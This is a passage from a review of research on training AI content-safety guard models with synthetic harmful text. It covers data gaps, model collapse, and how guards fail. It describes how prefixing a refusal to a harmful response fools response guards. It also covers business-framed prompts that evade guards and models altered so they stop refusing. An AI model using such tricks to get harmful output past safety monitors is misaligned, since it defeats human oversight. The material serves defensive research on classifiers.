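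Machine labels have worked well on other subjects too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on 48,330 machine-labeled examples of media bias. These classifiers performed nearly as well as those trained on experts' labels, and sometimes better. For a company that already has users' messages, labeling them by machine looks like a better choice than replacing them all with synthetic text, since its staff avoid most of the reading and the classifier still learns from human language. This does not help a company that has no such messages or isn't allowed to use them.

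### Adding synthetic text to human text

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, tested mixing human and synthetic training data, with both of the comparisons such a test needs. They used four datasets of human messages, from Twitter, Reddit, gaming chats on Discord, and a combination of Twitter and the social network Gab. The classifiers sorted each message into one of three to seven categories. The researchers trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on half of the human training data, replaced the other half with synthetic toxic text, and tested the classifiers on human messages.

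With BERT, training on half of the human data gave an average macro F1 of 0.532, and training on all of it gave 0.548. Synthetic text therefore only had to add 0.016 to match the missing half. But adding text from a GPT-4.1 model lowered the score to 0.526, and adding text from GPT-4o left it at 0.532. Translating the human examples into German and back worked better, at 0.547. The pattern with RoBERTa was similar, although GPT-4o's text helped slightly.

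Li and colleagues' own method did best, scoring 0.552 with BERT, just above the full human set, and 0.573 with RoBERTa, just below the full set's 0.576. They train a small generator on real toxic messages from each category instead of prompting a chatbot for abuse. They then alternate between two adjustments. One pushes the generator's sentences away from neutral sentences written by a language model, to keep them toxic. The other pushes them toward text that a second network classifies as a real message of the right category, to keep them believable. Without the neutral sentences and the step that uses them, BERT's score fell to 0.533, about the same as with no synthetic text. The method evidently works, but it still requires human-written abuse for every category.

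Earlier attempts had more trouble. For *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 Curie, a model from 2020, on six datasets. Four contained English hate speech, one toxic comments in German, and one patronizing language. For each dataset, they trained one copy on the toxic messages and another on the rest, then generated about 40,000 new messages with each. A classifier trained on the human data filtered out messages that didn't seem to fit their labels. For a well-known set of hateful tweets, it removed 96 percent of the synthetic messages labeled toxic.

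Mixing the surviving synthetic text with the human data generally did not help with hate speech, and it lowered the best classifier's macro F1 on those tweets from 0.93 to 0.84. Replacing the human data entirely lowered it to 0.46, and the classifier recognized the two classes about as well as guessing would. Synthetic text did help with patronizing messages when the researchers added it only to the rarer, patronizing class, raising the score from 0.72 to 0.74. They suspect that GPT-3's harm filter held back hateful text but let condescending text through.

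The researchers ran 12 statistical comparisons of full replacement with human data. Synthetic text did significantly worse in four and significantly better in none. The other eight do not show that it was just as good. On one dataset, the human-trained classifier averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so even a large difference could have gone undetected. The researchers had also tuned the generators on the same text that the test messages came from, which may have favored the synthetic text. In two datasets, some test messages were also in the training data, including 75 of the 609 German ones.

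Developers of current guard models mostly mix human and synthetic text, often using synthetic text for subjects where they have few human examples. The training data for *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) combines new human annotations, public datasets and synthetic text. In *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), about 37,000 of the 57,000 training examples come from general sources, including real chatbot conversations and human-written datasets. The other 20,000 were built around technical terms from finance, medicine and law. One is a synthetic request for ways to hide "haircuts," which in finance are reductions in an asset's assumed value. Few people would write such a request for a public dataset, and an ordinary labeler might not see the harm in it.

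Synthetic text can make a large difference to a classifier's performance. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for a guard model trained only on public datasets, without its usual synthetic data. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.20 on the paper's own benchmark of detailed rules, and from 0.70 to 0.49 on a test set from OpenAI. Some of the loss may come from having less data, since the removed data was not replaced with an equal amount of human text.

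### Seed examples, generators and filters

Synthetic text tends to work better when the generator has human examples to imitate. For *ToxiCraft*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 50 to 200 harmful tweets as seeds. GPT-4 first listed what made them harmful, then wrote new examples with randomly chosen settings for tone, swearing, irony, country and year, sometimes adding text before or after the message. The best tenth of the results were added to the seeds.

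On one dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, BERT trained on synthetic text had a macro F1 of 0.62 with 50 seeds, 0.75 with 100 and 0.89 with 200. Simpler prompting with the same 200 seeds gave only 0.63. The full human training set, which had about 840 harmful tweets, gave 0.86. If these figures hold, people would need to find and read about a quarter as many harmful tweets. With 200 seeds, BERT did better when trained on synthetic text than on human text for three of the study's four datasets, and worse for the fourth, which concerned political hate.

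But there are reasons to doubt the figures. Hui and colleagues took some of their baseline scores from an earlier paper. They also could not rule out a data leak on the dataset where their results were best, presumably because GPT-4 may have seen those tweets in training. Some scores are also strangely low. On another dataset, always answering "harmless" should give a macro F1 of about 0.44, yet the classifier trained with 50 seeds scored 0.15.

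The method also did not carry over well. Li and colleagues got the disappointing results described above when they used ToxiCraft's prompts with newer GPT models. Their task was harder because it covered several categories of abuse, but they suspect the models' safety training made the synthetic text too mild.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that generators differ in this way. Eight models received the same 155,380 prompts, each asking for a short monologue in which a fictional character gives a positive or negative view of some group. Llama 3.1 answered 99 percent of them, and a panel of six models judged 18.7 percent of its answers to be hate speech. GPT-4o-mini answered 70 percent, and the panel judged only 3.6 percent of its answers to be hate speech. That amounts to about 29,000 hateful passages from Llama and 4,000 from GPT-4o-mini. Counting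 refusals would miss most of this difference, because GPT-4o-mini usually answered without producing hate speech.

The choice of generator matters less for some other subjects. For general text classification in several languages, *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on synthetic and human data differed in performance by at most about 2 percent with two of its generators. The gap was larger in the main experiments.

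Developers can also train a generator to produce better examples of harmful content. *ToxiLab* (2024) tested open models as generators for five kinds of harmful content, with 2,500 test messages for each. Prompting alone often failed, and Google's Gemma refused to write hate speech. The researchers then tuned a Mistral model on human examples of hate, violence and sexual content. Classifiers trained with its output improved from an F1 of 0.53 to 0.84 on sexual content, but only from 0.61 to 0.67 on hate speech. On self-harm, which the tuning data did not cover, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.54. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers added examples from GPT to the tuning data. The main results include no classifier trained on human data alone, so they show which generator was better but not how much performance was lost by using synthetic text instead of human text.

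*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used generators with no safety restrictions and still got mixed results. The paper added up to a million synthetic requests to existing data to train a guard model with only 300 million parameters. On ToxicChat, a test set of real users' messages to a chatbot, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 with the first 100,000 synthetic requests, then fell to 0.55 with the full million. Scores also rose on HarmBench, but every request in that test is harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

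Next, they tried to generate harder examples. They started with a better classifier, which had an F1 of 0.69 on ToxicChat. They tuned a generator on examples that were difficult for a classifier, then trained the better classifier on the generator's output, and its F1 fell to 0.57. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator whenever the classifier got its examples wrong. The generator earned the reward by writing unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and the reverse, so the classifier's answers were marked wrong only because the labels were incorrect. After two rounds of this, F1 was down to 0.47.

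A badly placed threshold may have caused part of the first drop, because a measure that does not depend on the threshold rose at that stage. By the end of the second round, that measure had also fallen below its starting point. Adversarial training made the classifier worse on real users' messages, although the paper's summary presents it as part of the system's success.

A simple filter helped far more. Ilin and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and kept only the synthetic messages close to a real one. This raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 with a million unfiltered examples to 0.77 with a smaller, filtered set. The real messages came from the same source as the test data, so a developer without examples from its own users could not expect the same gain.

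Filters can also remove too much. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's filter kept only examples that a classifier trained on human text already identified with high confidence. Such examples are probably labeled correctly, but a new classifier would learn little from them. Unusual insults would be more useful for training, but they are among the examples the filter is most likely to discard.

### Human text from somewhere else

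Most of these experiments compare synthetic text with human text from the same source as the test data. A company launching a new service rarely has such text. It may instead have to choose between synthetic examples written for its own rules and human examples collected elsewhere under different rules.

Hui and colleagues trained one classifier on human tweets from one dataset and another on synthetic tweets generated from the same dataset, then tested both on a second dataset. The classifier trained on synthetic tweets did better, with a macro F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.55. It also beat a classifier trained on the second dataset's own human tweets, which scored 0.58, so that baseline may have been unusually weak.

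*PersonaHate* is a larger test of the same idea. To get a wide range of speakers, its developers had GPT-4o read hateful posts from the forum 4chan and describe the kind of person who might have written each one. Software chose the posts, so nobody had to read them to build the set. The developers combined the descriptions with ordinary fictional characters and had the eight models write in their voices about 34 groups. The six judge models labeled the results, from which the developers drew a balanced training set of about 67,000 passages. To check the labels, three people each judged 400 passages, and their majority agreed with the models on 87 percent.

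The researchers tested their classifiers on four outside datasets, three of them written by people. A small model trained only on the synthetic passages had an average F1 of 0.775. A classifier trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets averaged 0.785 in published results. Its highest score, 0.91, was on a set of tweets that may have been one of those 13 datasets, which would have given it an advantage. Another classifier, already trained on several rounds of hate speech collected to fool it, improved from about 0.75 to 0.78 after further training on the synthetic passages.

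These are among the best results so far for full replacement on hate speech, but the comparison is not controlled. The classifiers differ in design and in how much data they were trained on, and one of the four test sets is model-written. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also used one of the human-written test sets to decide how many of the six judges had to agree before a passage counted as hateful. They did not train the same model on 67,000 human-written messages from other sources, which would show more directly how training on synthetic text affects performance.

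## How synthetic harmful text differs from what people write

Classifiers trained on synthetic abuse usually do worse on real messages than on other synthetic messages, as Kazemi and colleagues found with bullying. This happens because of a distribution gap, a systematic difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later used on. Synthetic and real messages can differ in style, in which words go with which label, and in what share are harmful.

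### Three gaps and a theorem

Suppose a school trains a guard model on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them bullying, and then runs it on its students' chats.

In a text gap, the messages read differently. The synthetic messages might use full sentences and repeat one insult, while the students misspell words and allude to something that happened at lunch. In a label gap, the same wording goes with different labels. Among the synthetic messages, "loser" might appear only in those labeled as bullying, while the students mostly use it about themselves. In a frequency gap, harm is more common in one set. Half of the synthetic messages are bullying, but perhaps only one in 1,000 of the students' messages is.

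Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. Apart from a correction for limited samples, the limit is:

error in use ≤ error on the training source + distance between the two distributions + error of the best shared classifier

In symbols, this is ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ, where h is the school's classifier, S is the synthetic source and T is the real target.

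The error on the training source, ε_S(h), is the share of synthetic messages that the classifier gets wrong. It is easy to measure and often small.

Any two classifiers of the same type that the school could have trained have one rate of disagreement with each other on synthetic messages and another on real ones. The distance term, ½d, is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. Differences in the text that would not affect any such classifier therefore don't add to the distance.

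The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, synthetic plus real, that any single classifier of this type could achieve. If the synthetic labels count friendly teasing as bullying but the school's staff do not, no classifier can agree with both, so λ is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that training can fail for this reason even when the distance is zero.

An example shows why the three terms are added. If the best shared classifier gets 1 percent of synthetic messages and 3 percent of real messages wrong, λ is 4 percent. If the school's classifier gets 2 percent of synthetic messages wrong, the two classifiers disagree on at most 3 percent of synthetic messages, because one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. If the distance term is 10 points, they disagree on at most 13 percent of real messages. The shared classifier gets 3 percent of real messages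 wrong, so the school's classifier gets at most 13 + 3 = 16 percent wrong, which equals 2 + 10 + 4.

The theorem gives a worst case, and the real error may be much lower. Software can estimate the distance using unlabeled messages, so nobody has to read them, but estimating λ requires labeled real messages. In the theorem, every mistake also has the same weight, so if one message in 1,000 is bullying, a program that always answers "harmless" has an error of only 0.1 percent.

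A difference in how common bullying is in the synthetic and real messages can be enough to make the limit useless. A perfect bullying detector and a program that labels every message harmless would disagree on half of the school's synthetic messages but on only 0.1 percent of the real ones. The distance term would then be at least 49.9 percentage points, even if the synthetic bullying read exactly like the students'. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for predicting a classifier's score.

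### A narrower range of insults

Pletenev and colleagues found that models trained to rewrite toxic text politely did worse with synthetic training data, and they looked for the cause in the vocabulary. They altered the internal calculations of five open models to stop them from refusing, then had them turn neutral sentences from one existing dataset and negative reviews from another into abuse. This gave ten synthetic training sets. They trained the same polite-rewriting model separately on each set and on human-written abuse, then tested every version on toxic sentences from the human dataset.

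The human training data contained 390 distinct insults, and the synthetic sets each contained between 293 and 386. In text from the larger Qwen3 model, the most common swear word appeared 15,413 times, more than the next four combined. In the human data, the most common swear word appeared 6,080 times, fewer than the next four combined. The researchers scored the rewrites on a joint measure of politeness, fluency and preserved meaning. Training on human data gave a score of 0.481, compared with 0.428 to 0.459 for abuse made from neutral sentences and 0.322 to 0.362 for abuse made from reviews.

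Pletenev and colleagues call the narrow vocabulary the root cause, but their results only weakly support this. One synthetic set had 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human data, but scored just 0.338, while the highest-scoring synthetic set had 310. The large drops with reviews came mostly from rewrites that lost the original meaning. Rewriting is also a different task from classification. A guard model only has to recognize that a message is hostile, so it may handle unfamiliar insults better.

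According to *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), classifiers trained on human writing also often haven't learned to recognize toxic text from language models. A service whose users post machine-written abuse may therefore need synthetic examples even if it has plenty of human ones.

Human-written text can be just as unsuitable for training a classifier if it differs from the text the classifier will be used on. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation model. The messages people sent to OpenAI's models were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public datasets, and classifiers trained on the public data did badly on those messages. One version of the moderation model gave high hate scores to text containing a "#" sign, probably because so many of the hateful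 examples in its training data were tweets.

### When a refusal makes harm look safe

The "#" sign was a shortcut, a feature that correlated with the label in training but has nothing to do with harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a more serious shortcut in guard models that check a chatbot's responses.

To train such a guard, a developer needs both harmless and harmful responses to harmful prompts. The harmless ones are mostly refusals and often come from ordinary chatbots, while the harmful ones come from models without safety training. A guard can then classify many examples correctly just by checking for a refusal. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled harmless. In a second training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

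But a response can begin by refusing and then give the harmful answer anyway. To test how guards classify such responses, Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal at the start of each of 282 harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals and counted how often at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they inserted sentences that were not refusals, such as a fact about geography.

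WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, caught 67 percent of the 282 original responses. Adding a refusal flipped its verdict on 37.72 percent of the 282, so it then caught about 30 percent. Adding control sentences flipped 0.71 percent of the verdicts. On another test set of 394 harmful responses, refusals flipped 54.82 percent. Fragments of a refusal had a weaker effect than a complete one, which suggests that the guard was reacting to the refusal's meaning and not just to individual words.

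Two guards trained on more varied examples did far better. Their training data came from Aegis2, whose developers had a model write 5,200 additional safe responses that offered other help, explained the danger, or steered the conversation elsewhere. Refusals flipped these guards' verdicts on 5.57 and 4.93 percent of the 282 responses, close to the 5.28 and 3.55 percent flipped by the control sentences.

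Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard with and without the extra responses, so the comparison doesn't prove that variety made the difference. The guards also differ in size and in the models they were built from. If the explanation is right, though, the problem came from using different models to write the harmless and harmful examples, and adding more synthetic text largely fixed it.

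This kind of label gap increases the distance, because a classifier that relies on refusals and one that ignores them may agree on almost every training example but disagree whenever a harmful response includes a refusal. The gap need not increase λ, because a classifier that ignored refusals could do well on both the training data and real responses.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Even if synthetic messages read exactly like real ones and every label is correct, a classifier can perform worse than expected if harm is much rarer in use than in the data used to build and test it.

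Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. Its guard model catches 95 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. That gives 95 correct flags and about 400 false ones, so only about 19 percent of the flags are correct. A false positive rate of 0.05 percent would give about 50 false flags, and about 66 percent of the flags would be correct. These two false positive rates are close to the shares of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's older and newer classifiers.

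On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, the guard with the higher false positive rate would correctly flag 475 messages and wrongly flag about two. More than 99 percent of its flags would be correct, so its developer would have little warning of problems in deployment.

Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent are rarer still. They appear in about 0.05 percent of messages to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). At that frequency, about 11 percent of the example guard's flags would be correct with the higher false positive rate, and about half with the lower one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

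The guard's scores can be misleading in the same way. Suppose half the training data was harmful and the guard gives a message a 99 percent chance of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If in actual use only one message in 1,000 is harmful, the developer has to multiply those odds by 1/999. That gives odds of about 0.1 to 1, or a real chance of about 9 percent.

The mix of safe and unsafe examples also affects how strict a guard model is. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes starting from an even split and doubling the proportion of safe examples. The model then let through some borderline cases it had previously called unsafe. The developers used this effect to train a strict version and a loose one, and labeled the cases on which the two disagreed "controversial." But their description of those two versions has the proportions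 the other way round, so one of the two passages is probably a mistake.

### Why Qwen3Guard failed on new prompts

Another result for Qwen3Guard seems to show a large distribution gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it correctly classified only 33.8 percent of the prompts written for the study, compared with 91.0 percent of those from public datasets.

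There were only 145 new prompts, 135 of which should have been blocked. But the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so chance cannot explain the 57-point drop.

The two sets also differed in their share of harmless prompts, which made up more than a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. A guard that let everything through would therefore have seemed to get much worse on the new set. This difference matters little for Qwen3Guard, which blocked about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts, judging by the published rates. But it explains nearly all of the 26-point fall for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which blocked roughly one in five harmful prompts in either set. These figures are approximate because some of the study's counts are inconsistent.

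Young suspects that guards had overfitted to public tests, perhaps because their training data included some of the test prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination. Such overfitting does seem to happen. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector got an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on one that was new to it. The new test was JailbreakBench, which is one of the familiar public sources in Young's study, so whether a test is new depends on the model.

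The new prompts were also a different kind of attack from public prompts, which are often requests for something openly harmful, such as malware. Many of Young's prompts present the request as business or research. In one, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into a company's vendor database. In another, the writer asks what security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Many people would consider that a reasonable question, so some of the fall may reflect disagreement about what is harmful.

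The error rate on the business prompts was 96.8 percent across all the guards. The guards came from seven organizations and presumably had different training data, so the style and labeling of these prompts probably explain much of the fall in performance. Young also based the prompts on attacks that seemed likely to succeed.

The study gives no evidence that synthetic training data was the cause. Qwen3Guard was trained on more than 1.19 million human and synthetic examples, but its developers do not say how many were synthetic. Without a controlled comparison, nobody can tell whether the synthetic examples mattered.

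### Synthetic prompts that were harder than human ones

Synthetic text is not always easier. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes prompts for testing chatbots on sensitive subjects.

The system first divides a subject into topics and subtopics, which experts check. A model trained on 2,576 expert-written examples then adds a third, more detailed level. Another model searches for published documents about each topic and extracts details such as the country and the group affected. Finally, the system combines a topic with these details, a type of user and a purpose to produce a prompt.

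The researchers compared these structured prompts with human-written ones and with prompts that a model had written without the extra structure. They tested all three sets on four unnamed chatbots and had another model judge the responses. On self-harm, one chatbot responded unsafely to 9.89 percent of the structured prompts and 1.93 percent of the human-written ones, the largest ratio in the comparison. The smallest was on medical advice, where another chatbot's rates were 32.29 and 31.80 percent. The unstructured synthetic prompts mostly drew fewer unsafe responses than the human-written ones, so the structure seems to have mattered. Adding the third level of topics raised the average unsafe response rate on self-harm from 13.76 to 16.47 percent.

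The structured prompts were also harder for guard models to recognize as harmful. One guard classified 56.35 percent of them as safe, compared with 13.69 percent of the human-written prompts. Some of the structured prompts may have been harmless, since people who checked the self-harm prompts found that about 2 percent were general mental health questions.

The human comparison set was probably not very demanding either. It seems to have come from research on detecting suicidal posts in online forums, where people were not trying to get an unsafe answer from a chatbot. The judging model was wrong in 8.57 percent of a sample of 700 cases, an error rate larger than some of the differences between the sets. The study used the prompts for testing, not training, so it does not show that a guard model trained on them would do better. Even if synthetic prompts are harder than human ones, they may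 not resemble what a person in distress would write.

### Finding and narrowing a gap

Ben-David and colleagues offer a simple way to check for a gap between synthetic and real messages. The developer mixes the two sets and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's average error is e, a simplified version of the distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2e). An error of 50 percent, no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 10 percent gives 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. Software can do this without anyone reading the messages. But the classifier may pick up on something trivial, such as punctuation. The two sets also need about the same share of harmful messages, or the classifier may just detect the difference in how often they occur.

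To find shortcuts, Markov and colleagues removed words from training examples until the model's score dropped below 0.8, then looked at what was left. This shortened the average example from about 722 characters to 16. About 97 percent of the remaining key words were unsafe. The rest included punctuation marks and long passages the model had probably memorized.

Developers can often correct a shortcut that a model has learned by adding more synthetic text. OpenAI's model had learned to treat some mentions of ethnic groups as hateful, so the researchers filled sentence templates with either a group or an object, such as a blanket. They labeled an insult hateful only when it was aimed at a group. Qwen3Guard's developers similarly used hard negatives, pairing a request for a bomb with one for a cake.

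It may also be possible to remove a shortcut from a guard after training. Feng and colleagues identified the internal components most responsible for the refusal problem and switched them off. Across seven guards, the average share of flipped verdicts fell from 16.39 to 3.44 percent, and accuracy on ordinary responses changed little.

A developer can address a frequency gap by setting the classifier's threshold on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that their classifiers would refuse about 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method needs few or no labels because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

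Gaps between synthetic and human-written text are harder to close. OpenAI's researchers varied their synthetic self-harm examples by randomly choosing the narrator, the type of text and one required word. They also banned the phrase "self-harm" because it would have made the examples too easy to identify. These examples helped when the researchers had little other data, but later, adding unchecked synthetic text twice the size of their labeled dataset made the model worse.

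Markov and colleagues also measured the effect of adding different kinds of data. They started with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally 60,000 labeled messages from real traffic. They tested each version on real traffic, scoring it from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked harmful messages above harmless ones.

| Category | Public data | Synthetic added | Real traffic also added |
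|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Real messages helped far more than synthetic ones in all four categories. The comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic text, because the researchers had designed the synthetic examples mainly to correct the model's bias about ethnic groups, and newer models can write better ones. But it shows that a classifier can still have large gaps after training on about 160,000 examples from other sources.

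Unlabeled real messages can also help. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to predict whether a message came from the public data or from real traffic, using the classifier's internal numbers. The classifier learns to make that prediction harder while still labeling messages correctly, which reduces the distance between the two sources. With 100,000 unlabeled messages, this method raised the self-harm score of the model trained on public data from 0.063 to 0.281. But once the training data included the synthetic examples, the same method lowered the hate score from 0.551 to 0.476.

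A developer with a few labeled real messages can give them extra weight. Ben-David and colleagues analyze training that minimizes α times the error on real messages plus (1 − α) times the error on synthetic ones. This multiplies the possible penalty from the gap by (1 − α). In the school's case, the distance and λ together came to 14 points, so an α of 0.8 would reduce the possible penalty to 2.8 points. But the result would then depend more on the chance features of a small sample.

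People still have to label those messages, but software can help choose them. In each of three rounds, OpenAI's model scored 500,000 real messages, and the researchers selected about 2,000 for labeling, favoring those whose scores were high or uncertain. Of the selected messages, 1.85 percent concerned self-harm, compared with 0.09 percent of a random sample. At those rates, finding 37 such messages would take about 2,000 labels instead of 41,000. The labelers would read far fewer messages, but about 40 percent of those messages would contain some kind of harmful content, compared with 3.4 percent in a random sample.

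## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on generated data

A guard model trained on synthetic text inherits any gaps in the generator's output. If the trained models then write or label the data for their successors, the gaps can add up over generations. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse".

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each passage in the training set, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. Without any of the original articles in the training data, later generations became noticeably worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the originals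 into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. In one example of the models' output, the fifth generation was given a passage about medieval church towers and wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

Shumailov and colleagues give three causes of model collapse. A model may be too simple to represent the data, the training procedure may be imperfect, and each generation learns from a limited sample. Sampling alone can cause collapse, even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

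### How a rare insult disappears

Suppose a school has 1,000 messages, one of which contains a new insult. A model learns from them perfectly, so each message it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the insult. It writes 1,000 messages to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the insult is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

There is also a 37 percent chance that exactly one message contains it, in which case the risk of losing it in the next generation is the same. If two messages contain it, that risk falls to about 14 percent. Overall, the probability that the insult has vanished is 53 percent after two generations, 63 percent after three and 84 percent after ten. It cannot then return, because a model that learns only from the latest batch has no other source for it.

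Shumailov and colleagues show that an item with an initial share of q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. If the school repeated this experiment many times, the insult would eventually disappear in about 99.9 percent of runs and end up in every message in the other 0.1 percent. Averaged across all runs, it would still appear in one message per 1,000, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives.

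Larger batches greatly slow this down. With 10,000 messages per generation, the chance of losing the insult within three generations is below 1 percent. A real language model may also have learned an older insult from the web and could reintroduce it, but it could not do this with new slang that appears only in the school's messages.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether a model has "collapsed" depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on the model's average error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four are based on the model's output: it loses nearly all its variety, loses or blurs together whole types of example, loses only the rare examples, or includes things that would never occur in real data.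 The eighth is that adding training data no longer improves the model at the expected rate.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. By that standard, Shumailov and colleagues' language models may not have collapsed either. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, those models' error settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

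For safety, the loss of rare examples matters most. If an insult appears in one of every 1,000 messages and a guard model always misses it, the model's overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but every message containing that insult gets through. Schaeffer and colleagues think most of the catastrophic predictions are exaggerated, but they too consider the threat to rare cases real.

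Average scores can also hide other kinds of damage. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model was trained on 27,752 human-written biographies and then generated the training set for its own next round, five times in a row. Its test was to pick the right profession for a human-written biography from two options. In one version of the experiment, accuracy rose slightly after the first synthetic round, from 80.1 to 80.8 percent, while a measure of the performance gap between men's and women's biographies rose from 13.2 to 15.8 and reached 19.4 after five rounds.

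The evidence that synthetic text caused the gap to grow is mixed. Training on the human biographies had already raised it from 10.3 to 13.2. In another version, with a different prompting method, the gap peaked in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen to about chance. Still, a developer who checked only accuracy after the first round would have seen no problem.

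### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the school example, each new batch replaced the last. If the school instead kept the original 1,000 messages and added each new batch to them, the insult could become a smaller share of the data but could not disappear.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output. The first model learns from real data. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with some random noise, and the next model learns from those. If c is the first model's expected error, the error after n generations is:

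- c × n if each generation's data replaces the last
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulates

When the data accumulates, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the model 1/n as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone. The error is squared, so the batch adds only 1/n² as much to it. The second sum is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has.

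Some of the benefit comes from having more data. To isolate this effect, the researchers also considered replacing all the data each time with a larger, purely synthetic set. The error then grows slowly but without limit. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Replace everything | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
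| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Small language models trained on children's stories showed a similar pattern. Error rose when newly generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. (Even the "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.) In a model that generates images of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Keeping the old data may therefore protect average performance better than it protects rare cases.

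Later work extended the result and added conditions. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved the same limit for a large family of statistical models. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, showed that the contrast between replacement and accumulation holds for almost every individual run, not just on average. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation works even as the real share of the data shrinks toward zero, provided that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its settings and each batch is large enough. The required batch size grows very slowly with the number of generations. They also constructed models that violate these conditions, in which the first generation is excellent but the second can already fail, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

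*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its linear model, the synthetic data differs systematically from the real data, and the extra error disappears only if the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each model's errors come from random noise, which partly averages out. Synthetic abuse is probably closer to the case in *Strong Model Collapse*, since it tends to differ from real abuse in consistent ways, such as having a narrower vocabulary.

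### Checking generated data before reusing it

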